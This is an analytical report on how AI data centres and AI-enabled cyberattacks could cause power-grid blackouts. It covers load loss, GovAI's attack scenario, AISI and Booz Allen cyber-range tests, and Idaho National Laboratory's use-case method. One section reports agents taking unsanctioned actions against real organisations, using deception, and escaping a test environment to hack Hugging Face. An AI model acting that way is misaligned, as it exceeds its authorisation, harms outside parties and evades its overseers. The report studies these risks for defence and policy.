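The July 2026 event was at least a short chain reaction, because one loss of demand caused another. Each disconnection raised the voltage for the sites still connected, much as in Spain in 2025. But the second loss was only 37 per cent as large as the first, and the chain then stopped. For it to keep growing, each loss would have had to be at least as large as the one before.

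Virginia also had more voltage support than Spain did. Power stations stayed connected and absorbed surplus reactive power, up to 266 megavars at one nearby site. Two shunt reactors switched on about two and a half and three and a half minutes after the initial loss, which would have been too late in Spain.

High frequency is a less immediate danger on the eastern grid. The frequency rose by about 0.031 Hz for each 1,000 MW of load lost in 2024 and 0.024 Hz in 2026. If that relationship held for larger losses, a rise of 0.5 Hz would require losing 16,000 to 21,000 MW. The two main data centre clusters in northern Virginia have a combined maximum load of about 6,400 MW. Losing the same load on a smaller grid, such as the one in Texas, would raise the frequency more.

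Data centres can also cause trouble when they reconnect to the grid. Suppose the three-line city draws 900 MW, including 200 MW for data centres. Lightning disconnects a line, and the data centres switch to backup power. The other two lines then carry 350 MW each, within their 400 MW rating. If the data centres reconnect before the third line is back in service, the other two have to carry 450 MW each and both may trip. NERC reported no significant problems with reconnection in 2024 but recommended that utilities agree limits with data centres on how quickly their demand may return.

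### Why does AI training make power swing?

When thousands of processors train one model, each works on its own part of the calculation and then exchanges results with the others. Power use drops during the exchange and jumps when the next round of calculation begins. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that the power draw of an NVIDIA H100, a common AI processor, falls by 80 per cent almost instantly. If 50,000 processors drawing 700 W each cut their power use by that much at the same time, demand would fall by 28 MW. *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) puts the largest swings at hundreds of megawatts within seconds.

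A large grid can easily handle one change of 28 MW. The greater danger is resonance, in which small pushes at the right moments build up a large oscillation. For a simple oscillation, the effect of a repeated push is larger than that of a slow push of the same size by a factor of

1/√((1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²)

where *r* is the frequency of the pushes divided by the natural frequency of the oscillation, and ζ (zeta) measures how quickly the oscillation dies away by itself. If ζ is 0.05 and the frequencies match, the factor is 10. If the pushes come twice as fast as the natural oscillation, it is only about a third.

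A training job that repeated its calculation every five seconds would match the frequency of the slower of the two oscillations that preceded the Iberian blackout. With a damping ratio (ζ) of 0.05, the oscillation would reach 95 per cent of its full size in about 48 seconds, and a training job can run for weeks. That full size would also depend on the data centre's location and how strongly its power swings affected the oscillation.

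Faster swings in power demand could affect individual power stations. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) argues that these swings can excite resonance in rotating machinery, and says that utilities have begun to raise the problem. It also reports that AI campuses of 2,000 MW are already partly in operation.

Some evidence comes from real grids. NERC says it has observed significant oscillations from large loads. In March 2026 its president told FERC that data centres in Virginia and Texas had responded to grid instability and amplified it, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*. That description doesn't identify AI training as the cause. No public investigation has traced a blackout to power swings from AI training, so the case that they could set off a cascade still rests largely on physics and on measurements inside data centres.

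### Would ride-through rules solve the problem?

A ride-through rule requires a data centre to stay connected during voltage dips of a certain depth and length, or to restore its demand soon afterwards. Texas adopted one that took effect on 1 August 2026. A draft NERC white paper recommends using the Texas rule as a baseline for wider requirements, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*.

Some improvements only require changing settings. At a NERC technical conference (2026), a speaker presented a backup system that waits for one second of stable voltage before returning to the grid, then restores the load over ten seconds by default. It protects the computers without leaving the data centre on backup for hours.

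Older data centres are harder to fix. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, writes in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that some existing sites can't ride through faults and that some design changes would take years. Owners also have little reason to make these changes voluntarily, because switching to batteries costs them almost nothing, while losing power to the computers can be very expensive.

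ERCOT tells grid planners to assume the worst when a data centre's settings are in doubt. They should model it as disconnecting when voltage stays below 75 per cent of normal for 20 milliseconds, and as not returning during the simulation. All six dips in 2024 were deep and long enough to meet that test. If the owner can show that a site would stay connected, planners model it more favourably.

### Smoothing the swings

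Energy storage can smooth the power swings from training. *EasyRider* describes a power supply for each rack of processors that spreads a sudden change in power over 30 seconds or more. Spreading a 28 MW drop evenly over 30 seconds means storing only about 117 kWh, roughly what two electric car batteries hold. It is harder to absorb or deliver 28 MW almost instantly, many times an hour.

Software can do the same job by keeping processors busy when they would otherwise be waiting. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a program that does this by running extra calculations. The program could draw up to 800 W on each processor, which was limited to 1,020 W, and it removed the training pulses completely on a large cluster. But it wastes electricity, and it can't prevent a drop in demand if the processors lose power or shut down.

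Neither method stops a data centre from switching to backup during a voltage dip, so a site would need ride-through settings as well.

### Can data centres help stop a cascade?

Data centres could reduce their demand when a grid operator asks. In July 2026, grid demand from Virginia's data centres fell by more than 3,000 MW, and their computers could keep running on backup power. Shedding 1,500 MW of load could have averted the 2003 blackout. If operators could trigger such a drop deliberately, they would have a powerful remedy for a slow overload cascade.

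US grid operators are now writing rules for large power users such as data centres. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes proposals that include flexible service for large customers who can cut demand on request. The board of PJM, one of these operators, has asked its staff to develop payments for large users that PJM directs to use less power (Power Magazine). PJM also plans to require data centres that don't supply their own generation to switch to backup power before homes lose electricity (PJM, 2026).

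This remedy suits a power shortage or an overloaded line, but it would worsen an overvoltage cascade, as load shedding did in Spain. A mistaken command to every site could also cause a repeat of the Virginia event, so operators would need to limit how much demand can drop or return at once.

### What had NERC required by the end of 2026?

In September 2025, NERC issued a Level 2 alert asking grid companies to assess how prepared they were. It issued a Level 3 alert, its highest, on 4 May 2026. Utility Dive reports that the essential actions planned for the Level 3 alert included collecting detailed modelling data from data centres and studying stability at least once a year.

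On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest Virginia event, FERC (2026) ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by 31 December. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the standards passed their final ballot in October. NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). The standards need FERC's approval before they become mandatory.

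Draft rules published by NERC (2026) cover connection studies and modelling data, communication during operations, coordination of protection settings, and recording of disturbances. The rules would address two gaps described in MRO's *Large loads continue to reshape power grid planning and operations*: grid companies generally lack direct communication with the owners and operators of large loads, and they have few recordings of how these loads behave during faults.

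However, this first set of standards doesn't include a minimum ride-through requirement. PJM expects NERC to add one in 2027, and FERC has ordered NERC to submit its plan for further standards by 1 March that year. In November 2026, PJM asked FERC to approve ride-through provisions for its own region, citing the July event.

The proposed standards also apply only to sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kV or more. Forty data centres of 40 MW each would be exempt, although together they could disconnect 1,600 MW of load, slightly more than the grid lost in July 2024.

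## Could an AI system from outside the grid cause a blackout?

An AI system outside a grid company can still affect the grid. Attackers can use AI to break into a utility's computers, and an autonomous agent can enter systems without authorisation. Both kinds of intrusion happened to real organisations in 2026, but no public investigation has traced a blackout to either. Causing a blackout of a few hours would be far easier than causing one that lasts a week, and people who disagree about the danger often have blackouts of different severity in mind.

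### What would a $100 billion blackout take?

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines a scenario in which attackers use AI to cause $100 billion of economic damage. GovAI is a research organisation that studies AI policy. Its argument has six premises:

1. Damage of $100 billion would require a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week.
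2. That is four orders of magnitude more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.
3. Attackers could do it by physically damaging critical equipment, or by triggering a cascade and then keeping the power off.
4. Neither pathway has a single narrow technical bottleneck.
5. The binding constraint appears to be operational capacity, because attackers would have to coordinate many different capabilities against dozens to hundreds of targets.
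6. AI that enabled low-skilled attackers to do this would probably pose more serious risks in other fields. The most capable states may already be able to do it, but outside active conflict they have strong reasons to fear retaliation or escalation.

GovAI concludes that an attack causing $100 billion of damage is a poor trigger for costly safeguards against it. Attacks causing $10 billion of damage look qualitatively easier, so they may be a more useful threshold.

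The first premise implies a cost of about $143 per person per day ($100 billion divided by 700 million person-days). As a rough check, the 2003 blackout cost $4 billion to $10 billion, or $80 to $200 per person-day if all 50 million people lost power for one day. SecurityBrief US cites higher damage estimates from a scenario by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, in which a cyberattack on the US grid costs $243 billion, or over $1 trillion in an extreme version. Those figures estimate the harm from a prolonged outage and don't measure an attacker's chance of causing one.

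The second premise means dividing 700 million person-days by 10,000, which leaves 70,000, the equivalent of 280,000 people losing power for six hours. But past attacks reflect what attackers chose to do as well as what they could do. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* says there is strong evidence that China has gained access to US energy systems without causing outages. It also says that US Cyber Command reportedly switched power off and on in Venezuela in January 2026, during the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro. Both cases fit GovAI's view that states hold back outside active conflict.

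Defenders have also stopped some attacks. ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid* reports that Poland stopped an attack on two combined heat and power plants in December 2025. The attack could have cut off heat for nearly 500,000 people.

### Why is it harder to keep the power off?

An attacker may need only one disconnection to start a cascade on a grid without N-1 security, and several close together on a grid that has it. The utility starts restoring power as soon as it can, so an attacker would also have to block the recovery to cause a week-long blackout.

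Recovery can be quick even after a total collapse. Spain restored its grid within 12 to 16 hours in 2025, helped by its connections to France and Morocco, according to the International Energy Agency. If 50 million people had waited the full 16 hours, they would have lost about 33 million person-days of power, less than 5 per cent of the total in GovAI's scenario.

Russia's attacks on Ukraine show how hard it can be to keep a grid down by force. Power Magazine reports that Russia first attacked mainly transmission substations, then shifted to power stations after Ukraine showed it could reconnect a fragmented grid. By September 2023, more than 6,500 missiles and 3,500 drones had destroyed about half of Ukraine's energy infrastructure.

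To prolong a blackout, attackers using only software would need to damage equipment that takes months to replace, or keep interrupting the recovery while utilities isolated the affected computers and crews worked switches by hand. A utility that had never practised working without its computers would be an easier target than Ukraine's grid companies, which have had years of practice under attack.

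The $10 billion threshold is much closer to an ordinary cascade. At the same cost per person-day, it equals 50 million people without power for about 34 hours. The 2003 blackout was close to that scale and involved no attacker. A cyberattack has also done this much damage, though not through a blackout. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse* puts the damage from NotPetya, malware that spread through unpatched Windows computers, at more than $10 billion.

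### How could AI relax the constraint?

Coordinating attacks on a hundred targets would normally take a large organisation with many kinds of specialist. AI could replace some of those people, because one group can run many copies of an agent at once. In *SoK*, a review of AI and critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) expect AI to make attacks cheaper, increase the number of potential attackers and leave defenders less time to respond.

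However, running more copies of an AI system doesn't automatically provide the knowledge an attack requires. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) draws on the security company Kaspersky's review of roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations, and argues that few attackers understand the machinery well enough to sabotage it. Malware aimed at Israeli water plants, for example, could not do any damage because a logic error made it destroy itself first.

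Language models may narrow that gap by explaining how industrial equipment works. But a large grid attack also requires some idea of how power will shift after each disconnection, which is hard to predict even for engineers with a full model of the network. Copies of one agent would also tend to make the same mistake at every site, and this common-mode failure would help the defenders.

Outsiders could also act through AI that a grid company already uses. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an attacker tampers with information that a transmission operator's AI assistant relies on. The assistant then recommends an unsafe action, and an operator under time pressure accepts it.

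### How have attackers used AI so far?

AI has sped up real attacks on industrial organisations, but the best-documented one failed to reach the machinery. In a campaign that began in late 2025, an unidentified attacker used Claude and GPT models against several Mexican government organisations, including a water utility serving the Monterrey region. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, Claude identified a system close to the utility's industrial controls as a potentially critical target without being told to look for one. The attempt to get into those controls failed. Dragos, the security company that analysed the attack, found that the AI had made known industrial techniques much faster to use but had not invented new ones.

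In August 2026, US agencies including the FBI warned that attackers were using AI-generated code against Siemens industrial controllers in sectors such as water and energy. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* reports that the agencies thought the attackers were probably gathering information for future attacks.

Other attacks in 2026 caused physical disruption. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that within six months, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI. The British shutdown was also the loss of a single power station, which N-1 security covers.

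### What do tests of AI hacking show?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. In one range, Cooling Tower, the task is to attack an industrial control system. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the part with ordinary computers, so the result revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model soon completed the range.

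In December, two OpenAI models solved a harder range called Zero Energy, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Despite its name, this range simulates the office network of a research company and includes no power equipment. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* says AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

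Booz Allen, a US contractor that sells cybersecurity services, tested models on real industrial controllers in an isolated laboratory. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the zone containing the controllers. Another model identified a protection relay as safety-critical and found a possible way to control it. The models needed human approval before taking any physical action.

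| Test | Setting | Best result | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Cooling Tower | Simulated industrial control system | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Active defenders; the model began with access to the network |
| Booz Allen | Laboratory version of a factory | All eight objectives | A power grid |
| AISI, Zero Energy | Simulated company network with strong security | Solved in all 12 attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra | Human defenders and industrial equipment |

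The Zero Energy result may overstate the danger. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave them a better starting position than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", so the result may also understate what the models can do.

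Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The security of real networks matters for grids because failures in ordinary computers can endanger them, as happened when FirstEnergy's alarms stalled in 2003.

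Planning an attack is easier for AI than completing one. Frenos, another security company, tested ten models on planning attacks against simulated industrial systems. The three best produced workable plans in about 90 per cent of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. But the models sometimes omitted critical steps or assumed access they didn't have. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi* puts their full success rate at 18 to 32 per cent.

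The best open-weight model, which anyone can download, produced workable plans in 36 per cent of attempts. The gap between open-weight and leading models offers some protection against less skilled attackers, but it may not last long. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in cyber capability, and later measured a smaller gap.

### Can an agent attack a real system without orders?

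AISI reports that in 2026 it compared two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* says the institute found that, during these tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions, some of which targeted real people and organisations. AISI said it knew of no real-world harm.

The agents had internet access because AISI wanted them to have the same tools as a real attacker. According to DataCentreNews UK, AISI's explanation is that the agent persistently pursued its assigned goal and tried routes its operators had not intended, including deception. AISI contained the incident within about an hour. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access and added live monitoring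 before resuming most of its work.

In a larger incident, hundreds of agents escaped from OpenAI's cybersecurity test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'*.

These incidents show that agents can break into a real organisation without a person choosing it as a target. They also show that many agents can take part in one intrusion, which bears directly on GovAI's constraint. But both groups of agents were already working on hacking exercises, so the incidents provide little evidence about agents doing office work. None of these accounts describes an agent gaining control of industrial equipment.

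To cause a blackout, a stray agent would have to get into a utility's network, reach the grid's controls and disconnect important equipment. Such an accident seems more likely to affect one substation than a hundred, and a grid with N-1 security would usually survive the loss of one. If containing the agent took an hour, that would be far too slow in a cascade like Spain's. Fear of retaliation may restrain states, but it would not deter an agent that acted without anyone's direction.

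### How likely is a blackout caused by AI?

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, gave the most prominent warning in a *Guardian* interview published on 3 November 2026. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," he said. He did not necessarily mean a nuclear accident. Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, describes the event as an AI-powered attack on energy infrastructure that causes "a massive brownout" and takes down power grids or the financial system for an extended period. NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon* calls it a temporary blackout. Hinton said the world could recover from it.

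Hinton pointed to the recent incidents with hacking agents as a cause for concern. They support his claim that AI can attack organisations without permission, but not his date of 2026 or 2027. They also don't show that an agent could use access to a company's computers to cause a power failure. Hinton is an expert in machine learning, so he is a better guide to what agents may soon be able to do than to how a grid would respond.

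Kevin Mandia, founder of the cybersecurity company Mandiant, expects a major AI-enabled attack to hit a few specific targets instead of many sectors at once. Axios' *The Big One* (2026) reports that he listed utilities first among the possible targets. His forecast is a professional judgement and doesn't rule out a local blackout.

CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* argues that US agencies have coordinated poorly even during smaller cyberattacks and need a stronger central operation for a major one. Poor coordination could make a blackout last longer, though it wouldn't make a cascade more likely to start.

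Hinton and GovAI disagree less than they seem to. The obstacles GovAI describes apply to a week-long blackout affecting 100 million people, while Hinton describes something the world could recover from. An AI-assisted attack that cut off one city for an afternoon would match Mandia's forecast and perhaps part of Hinton's. If it affected a million people for six hours, it would cause 1/2,800 as many person-hours of lost power as GovAI's scenario.

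## How does use-case analysis find these dangers before deployment?

Use-case analysis is a structured study of one intended use of AI: its task, inputs, authority, possible failures and consequences. A utility can do this before it buys or builds anything. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, published a method for power grids in a white paper in September 2025 and a workbook in February 2026. A company using the method must work out what will happen if its software stops, makes a mistake or responds too late. The method is weaker on cascades because it examines each use separately.

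### Why study a use instead of a model?

Suppose a utility's forecasting model again predicts 720 MW for the three-line city on a day when demand reaches 900 MW. If the utility uses the forecast only for a monthly price report, the error does little harm. If planners use it to decide which local power stations to run, the city may lack N-1 security that afternoon. If software uses it to charge home batteries automatically, the error can also add demand at the worst time, before anyone has reviewed the forecast. A test of the model's accuracy would give the same result in all three cases.

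Stewart and colleagues warn in their white paper that a use they rate as moderate in one system may be high in another, depending on how much the utility relies on it. They would let an AI system text customers about outages on its own, but want a person to supervise one that controls a transmission circuit breaker.

According to *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, some suppliers of industrial control systems have also proposed a "bright line" that would bar generative AI from acting alone in high-consequence control. A person would make the final decision, because generative AI can respond differently to the same input. The suppliers are more comfortable with deterministic machine learning, which always produces the same output from the same input.

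Deterministic software is easier to test, but it can still have common-mode failures, because 100,000 chargers running the same program on the same wrong forecast would all start charging at the same time.

Use-case analysis also forces a company to define what it wants AI to do. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an unnamed utility whose executives ordered staff to use AI for "planned outage optimization" at its power stations. Plant managers, engineers and the finance department each understood this differently. The team eventually identified four separate tasks: sequencing jobs, guiding junior planners, finding lessons in old records and allocating resources. Nobody could have rated the consequences of the original instruction, because the four tasks can go wrong in different ways.

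### How does the Idaho method work?

Staff from operations, IT, cybersecurity, legal and other departments work through the method together. They describe a problem, then look for a match in a catalogue of 25 uses. Each use has a consequence level, which rates how much harm a failure could do, regardless of how likely the failure is.

| Consequence level | What a failure could cause | Examples | Uses |
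|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Wasted work or missed savings | Predicting equipment failures, analysing past incidents | 8 |
| Moderate | Financial loss or poorer reliability, usually with time for people to step in | Forecasting, energy trading, demand response | 9 |
| High | Long outages, unsafe conditions or damaged equipment | Locating faults, connection studies, coordinating batteries and chargers | 6 |
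| Highest | Cascading outages, with no time for human review | Autonomous control of grid protection | 2 |

The catalogue also rates how ready the technology is. Jones and colleagues class both of the highest-consequence uses as "future state", which generally means widespread use is more than three to five years away. But they class three of the six high-consequence uses as "ready now", including software that coordinates batteries and chargers.

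Next, the team considers three ways the system could fail: it could be unavailable, inaccurate or too slow. In an example from Stewart and colleagues, a utility can probably find a fault by hand if its fault-locating software is unavailable, but a crew may dig in the wrong place if the software is inaccurate. Software that detects a falling line must respond quickly enough to prevent a wildfire, while a planning program can take much longer.

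The team then scores the possible harm from 0 to 5 in nine categories:

- the number of customers who lose power
- the length of the outage
- safety
- damage to equipment
- privacy
- loss of critical data
- economic cost
- standard reliability statistics
- reputation

A score of 1 means the company could easily manage the problem, 3 means it would need a significant response, and 5 means serious harm. A total of 0 to 15 is low risk, 16 to 30 is medium and 31 to 45 is high.

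Medium and high totals require a deeper analysis. The team first sets the limits of the system's authority by writing down which decisions the AI will make, which remain with people, and when the AI must stop and alert someone. It also describes the worst state the grid could reach if the AI failed completely, and what the fallback would be. For each of the three ways of failing, the team explains how the failure could happen, what its effects would be, and how someone could detect it. The team then lists security threats and chooses safeguards.

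### A worked example: home batteries and car chargers

A hypothetical company uses an AI program to control 10,000 home batteries and 10,000 car chargers in the three-line city. Each battery can supply or draw 5 kW, and each charger draws 7 kW. The program's inputs are a price forecast, the charge left in each battery and the time each owner needs the car. It decides when every device runs, within limits the owners set. It receives no measurements from the three lines.

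At 18:00, the city's homes and businesses use 770 MW. The batteries supply 50 MW of that and the chargers are off, so the lines carry 720 MW, which is below their secure total of 800 MW.

A data error then makes 18:00 look like the cheapest time to charge, and the program sets every device to charge. The batteries stop supplying 50 MW and start drawing 50 MW, while the chargers draw another 70 MW. The load on the lines rises by 170 MW to 890 MW. Each line carries about 297 MW, three-quarters of its rating, so no overload alarm sounds, but the city has lost its N-1 security because the failure of one line would now overload the other two.

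Lightning then strikes one line, and relays correctly disconnect it. The other two lines now carry 445 MW each, above their 400 MW rating. Voltage sags, but transformers automatically restore it for customers, which brings their demand back up. If nothing reduces the load, the two lines trip and the city blacks out.

The surrounding grid now has 890 MW too much generation. A large grid should survive that, so the worst outcome here is probably a blackout in one city. A fleet 20 times as large, spread across a country, would be more dangerous because the same mistake would add 3,400 MW of demand within moments, almost twice the largest loss that Britain's grid operator plans for. That could cause a frequency collapse without any line failing first.

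Once the lightning has struck, reversing the company's command keeps the city's power on only if the reversal arrives before the two remaining lines trip. The load then falls back to 720 MW, and each line carries 360 MW.

The load also depends on what the devices do when the company switches off the program. If each device keeps following its last command, the lines continue to carry 890 MW. If the batteries and chargers all stop instead, the load falls to 770 MW and the city regains its N-1 security. The chargers could then start at random times overnight. If each needed two hours and they were spread evenly over eight hours, about 2,500 would run at once, drawing 17.5 MW instead of 70 MW. The devices would have to store these fallback instructions in case they lost their connection to the company.

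Stopping everything isn't always safe, though. Suppose homes and businesses are using 840 MW and the batteries are supplying 50 MW, so the lines carry 790 MW. If the company's server fails and the batteries stop, the load on the lines rises to 840 MW and the city loses its N-1 security. This happens without any wrong decision by the AI, because the city was relying on the batteries.

The score for this use depends on which failure the team imagines. The table gives illustrative scores for a team that considers only the inconvenience to individual customers and for one that follows the example through to the blackout.

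| Category | Customers inconvenienced | City blacked out |
|---|---|---|
| Customers without power | 0 | 4 |
| Length of outage | 0 | 3 |
| Safety | 0 | 3 |
| Damage to equipment | 1 | 1 |
| Privacy | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of critical data | 0 | 0 |
| Economic cost | 1 | 4 |
| Reliability statistics | 0 | 4 |
| Reputation | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **4 (low)** | **23 (medium)** |

Only the second total requires the deeper analysis, so a team that hasn't already thought about the lines and the lightning may never reach the questions that would make it consider them.

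### Can a catastrophic failure get a low score?

A failure could score the maximum of 5 each for customers without power, length of outage and safety, and 0 for everything else. Its total of 15 would count as low risk. A use with nine fairly minor problems, each scoring 2, would total 18 and count as medium risk.

One objection is that no real blackout would score like that, because a long outage affecting many people would also cost money, worsen the reliability statistics and damage the company's reputation. Even one point for each of these would raise the total to 18, enough to require the deeper analysis.

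The reply is good, but the same arithmetic underrates the largest outages. Suppose a national blackout scores 5 in all six categories that an outage directly affects: customers, duration, safety, cost, reliability statistics and reputation. The total is 30, which is only medium risk. To count as high risk, the blackout would also have to damage equipment, expose private data or destroy critical data. A large cascade would probably do enough damage to add the extra point, but relays disconnect equipment to prevent such damage. The rating of a national blackout shouldn't depend on whether equipment is also damaged.

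The practical effect is limited because medium and high totals both lead to the deeper analysis. The catalogue is a second check because it puts autonomous grid control at the highest level whatever the total. The scoring form has a space for the catalogue's rating but no rule for whether the rating or the total prevails if they disagree. A simple remedy would be to require the deeper analysis whenever customers without power, length of outage or safety scores a 5.

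### Why does the catalogue rate trading and demand response as moderate?

Jones and colleagues rate energy trading as moderate because a bad bid mainly loses money, other systems control the physical equipment, and the company can correct its mistake in the next trading period. They also rate demand response as moderate, because people oversee it and the effect on each customer is small.

These reasons make sense when one company makes one mistake, but not when many companies make the same mistake at once, as in the earlier example of 20 trading programs that share a price forecast. In that case, the jump in demand has already happened by the next trading period.

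The white paper by Stewart and colleagues lists this danger, synchronised responses that destabilise frequency or voltage, among its general risks. But none of the nine scores covers what other companies' systems might do at the same time, so a team can complete the scoring form without considering it.

The ratings also depend on what a company calls its product. Software that coordinates solar panels, batteries and car chargers is a "distributed energy resource management system", which the catalogue rates high. Jones and colleagues warn that its errors can cascade across several local power lines. Software that controls smart devices in homes to reduce peak demand is "demand response", which the catalogue rates moderate. The two can control the same chargers and batteries, and Stewart and colleagues list tools from one supplier, Kraken, as examples of both.

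Human oversight is also a doubtful reason for the lower rating. In a separate guide to costs, Jones and colleagues write that demand response can involve millions of devices and may need to respond in less than a second. People can't check each command in such a system, though they can set limits in advance and review its performance afterwards.

A company could get a more accurate rating by scoring its own system instead of accepting the catalogue's rating. The workbook is designed for this, and the white paper warns that its rankings depend on context. But a busy company may see its product rated "moderate" in the catalogue and do only the minimum.

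### What are the risks of not using AI?

Operators can also cause outages by keeping an old method that is slow or inaccurate. Stewart and colleagues therefore also rate the consequences of not using AI. The table lists these ratings beside the workbook's ratings for similar uses with AI.

| Use | If the AI fails | If the utility does without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | High | High |
| Predicting equipment failures | Low | Low |
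| Managing outages | High | Moderate |
| Autonomous grid control | Highest | Moderate |

On these ratings, the case for AI is weakest where AI would have the most authority. Stewart and colleagues expect human operators to make slower and poorer decisions as grids become more complex, but still rate this as less serious than a failure of autonomous control.

The comparison isn't enough to decide whether a utility should adopt AI, because it leaves out how likely each failure is. An AI system that fails badly once in 20 years could be better than a manual process that causes smaller delays in every storm. To choose between them, the utility would need to know how often each fails and how much harm each failure does.

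Some evidence of AI's benefits comes from local networks. Stewart and colleagues cite a report that AI at Entergy Louisiana, a US utility, had prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes of lost power, an average of about 90 minutes each. The system uses smart meter data to predict which local transformers are close to failure. The figure depends on an estimate of how many transformers would otherwise have failed, so it is less certain than a count of actual outages, and it covers local faults rather than cascades.

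In the workbook, the comparison with current practice is optional and unscored, but it would be useful for the battery company. Without AI, many owners might plug in their cars when they got home or set timers for midnight, and either habit could also overload the lines. A fair analysis would compare the AI with those habits and with a simple program that staggers the starting times.

### Would the method have flagged the alarm software of 2003?

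Idaho National Laboratory has not published a test of its method on the 2003 blackout, so the analysis here is this report's own. FirstEnergy's alarm program was not AI, but its job was to tell operators when something was wrong, which AI systems are beginning to do.

The closest entry in the catalogue is AI that monitors local grids, which Jones and colleagues rate as low consequence. One of their reasons is that traditional alarms and human monitoring would still detect a problem if the AI missed it, but traditional alarms failed in the 2003 blackout.

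The score would probably have been low too. A team imagining the loss of the alarms on an ordinary day could reasonably have expected no outage, because operators still had their screens and telephones. With a total of 15 or less, the team would not have had to do the deeper analysis.

However, the workbook has general questions for every use, whatever its score. One is how the company would detect each kind of failure, and how quickly. In 2003, FirstEnergy's IT staff took almost an hour and a half to learn that the alarms were missing. A careful team could have discovered in advance that the operators would get no warning if the alarm program stalled.

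Use-case analysis could have exposed the flaw, but only if someone had distinguished between the program and the computer running it. The system automatically paged IT staff when a server failed, but the program stalled before the server failed. A less careful team could have answered "we would get a page," correctly describing a server failure but missing the earlier stall.

The white paper's scoring categories would have helped more. One of them, "ability to reason about" the system, covers how much harder a failure would make it to understand what the grid is doing. Losing the alarms would have scored highly on this. The workbook drops that category and instead splits loss of power into two, one for the number of customers and one for duration.

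Even a perfect study of the alarms would not have predicted the blackout, because it would not have covered the overgrown trees, the generous line ratings, the relay settings or the trouble with MISO's state estimator. Each might have seemed manageable in a separate study, but the blackout depended on a combination of several of them.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines the commands that people and machines give. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a blackout, then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. They check each command on the diagram for four ways it could be unsafe, then work out what could lead to each one.

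Applied to the battery company, the four types look like this:

| Type of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| A necessary command is missing | The company doesn't stop charging after a line fails |
| A command is unsafe in the circumstances | The company starts every device when the lines already carry more than 630 MW |
| A command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The order to stop charging arrives after the lines have tripped |
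| A command lasts too long or stops too soon | The batteries supply power until they all run out during the evening peak |

The 630 MW figure is the secure total of 800 MW minus the 170 MW that the devices would add. It gives the company a specific rule, which is never to add more demand than the lines can carry securely. The diagram shows that the company can't follow this rule because its program receives no information about the lines. The analysts have found this dangerous gap without assuming that any equipment is broken.

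This makes STPA well suited to cascades, in which relays and other devices can each work as designed and still cause harm together. It would also have been a good way to examine the 2003 alarms. The diagram would have included the information reaching FirstEnergy's operators, and the analysts would have considered what the operators would believe if that information stopped arriving.

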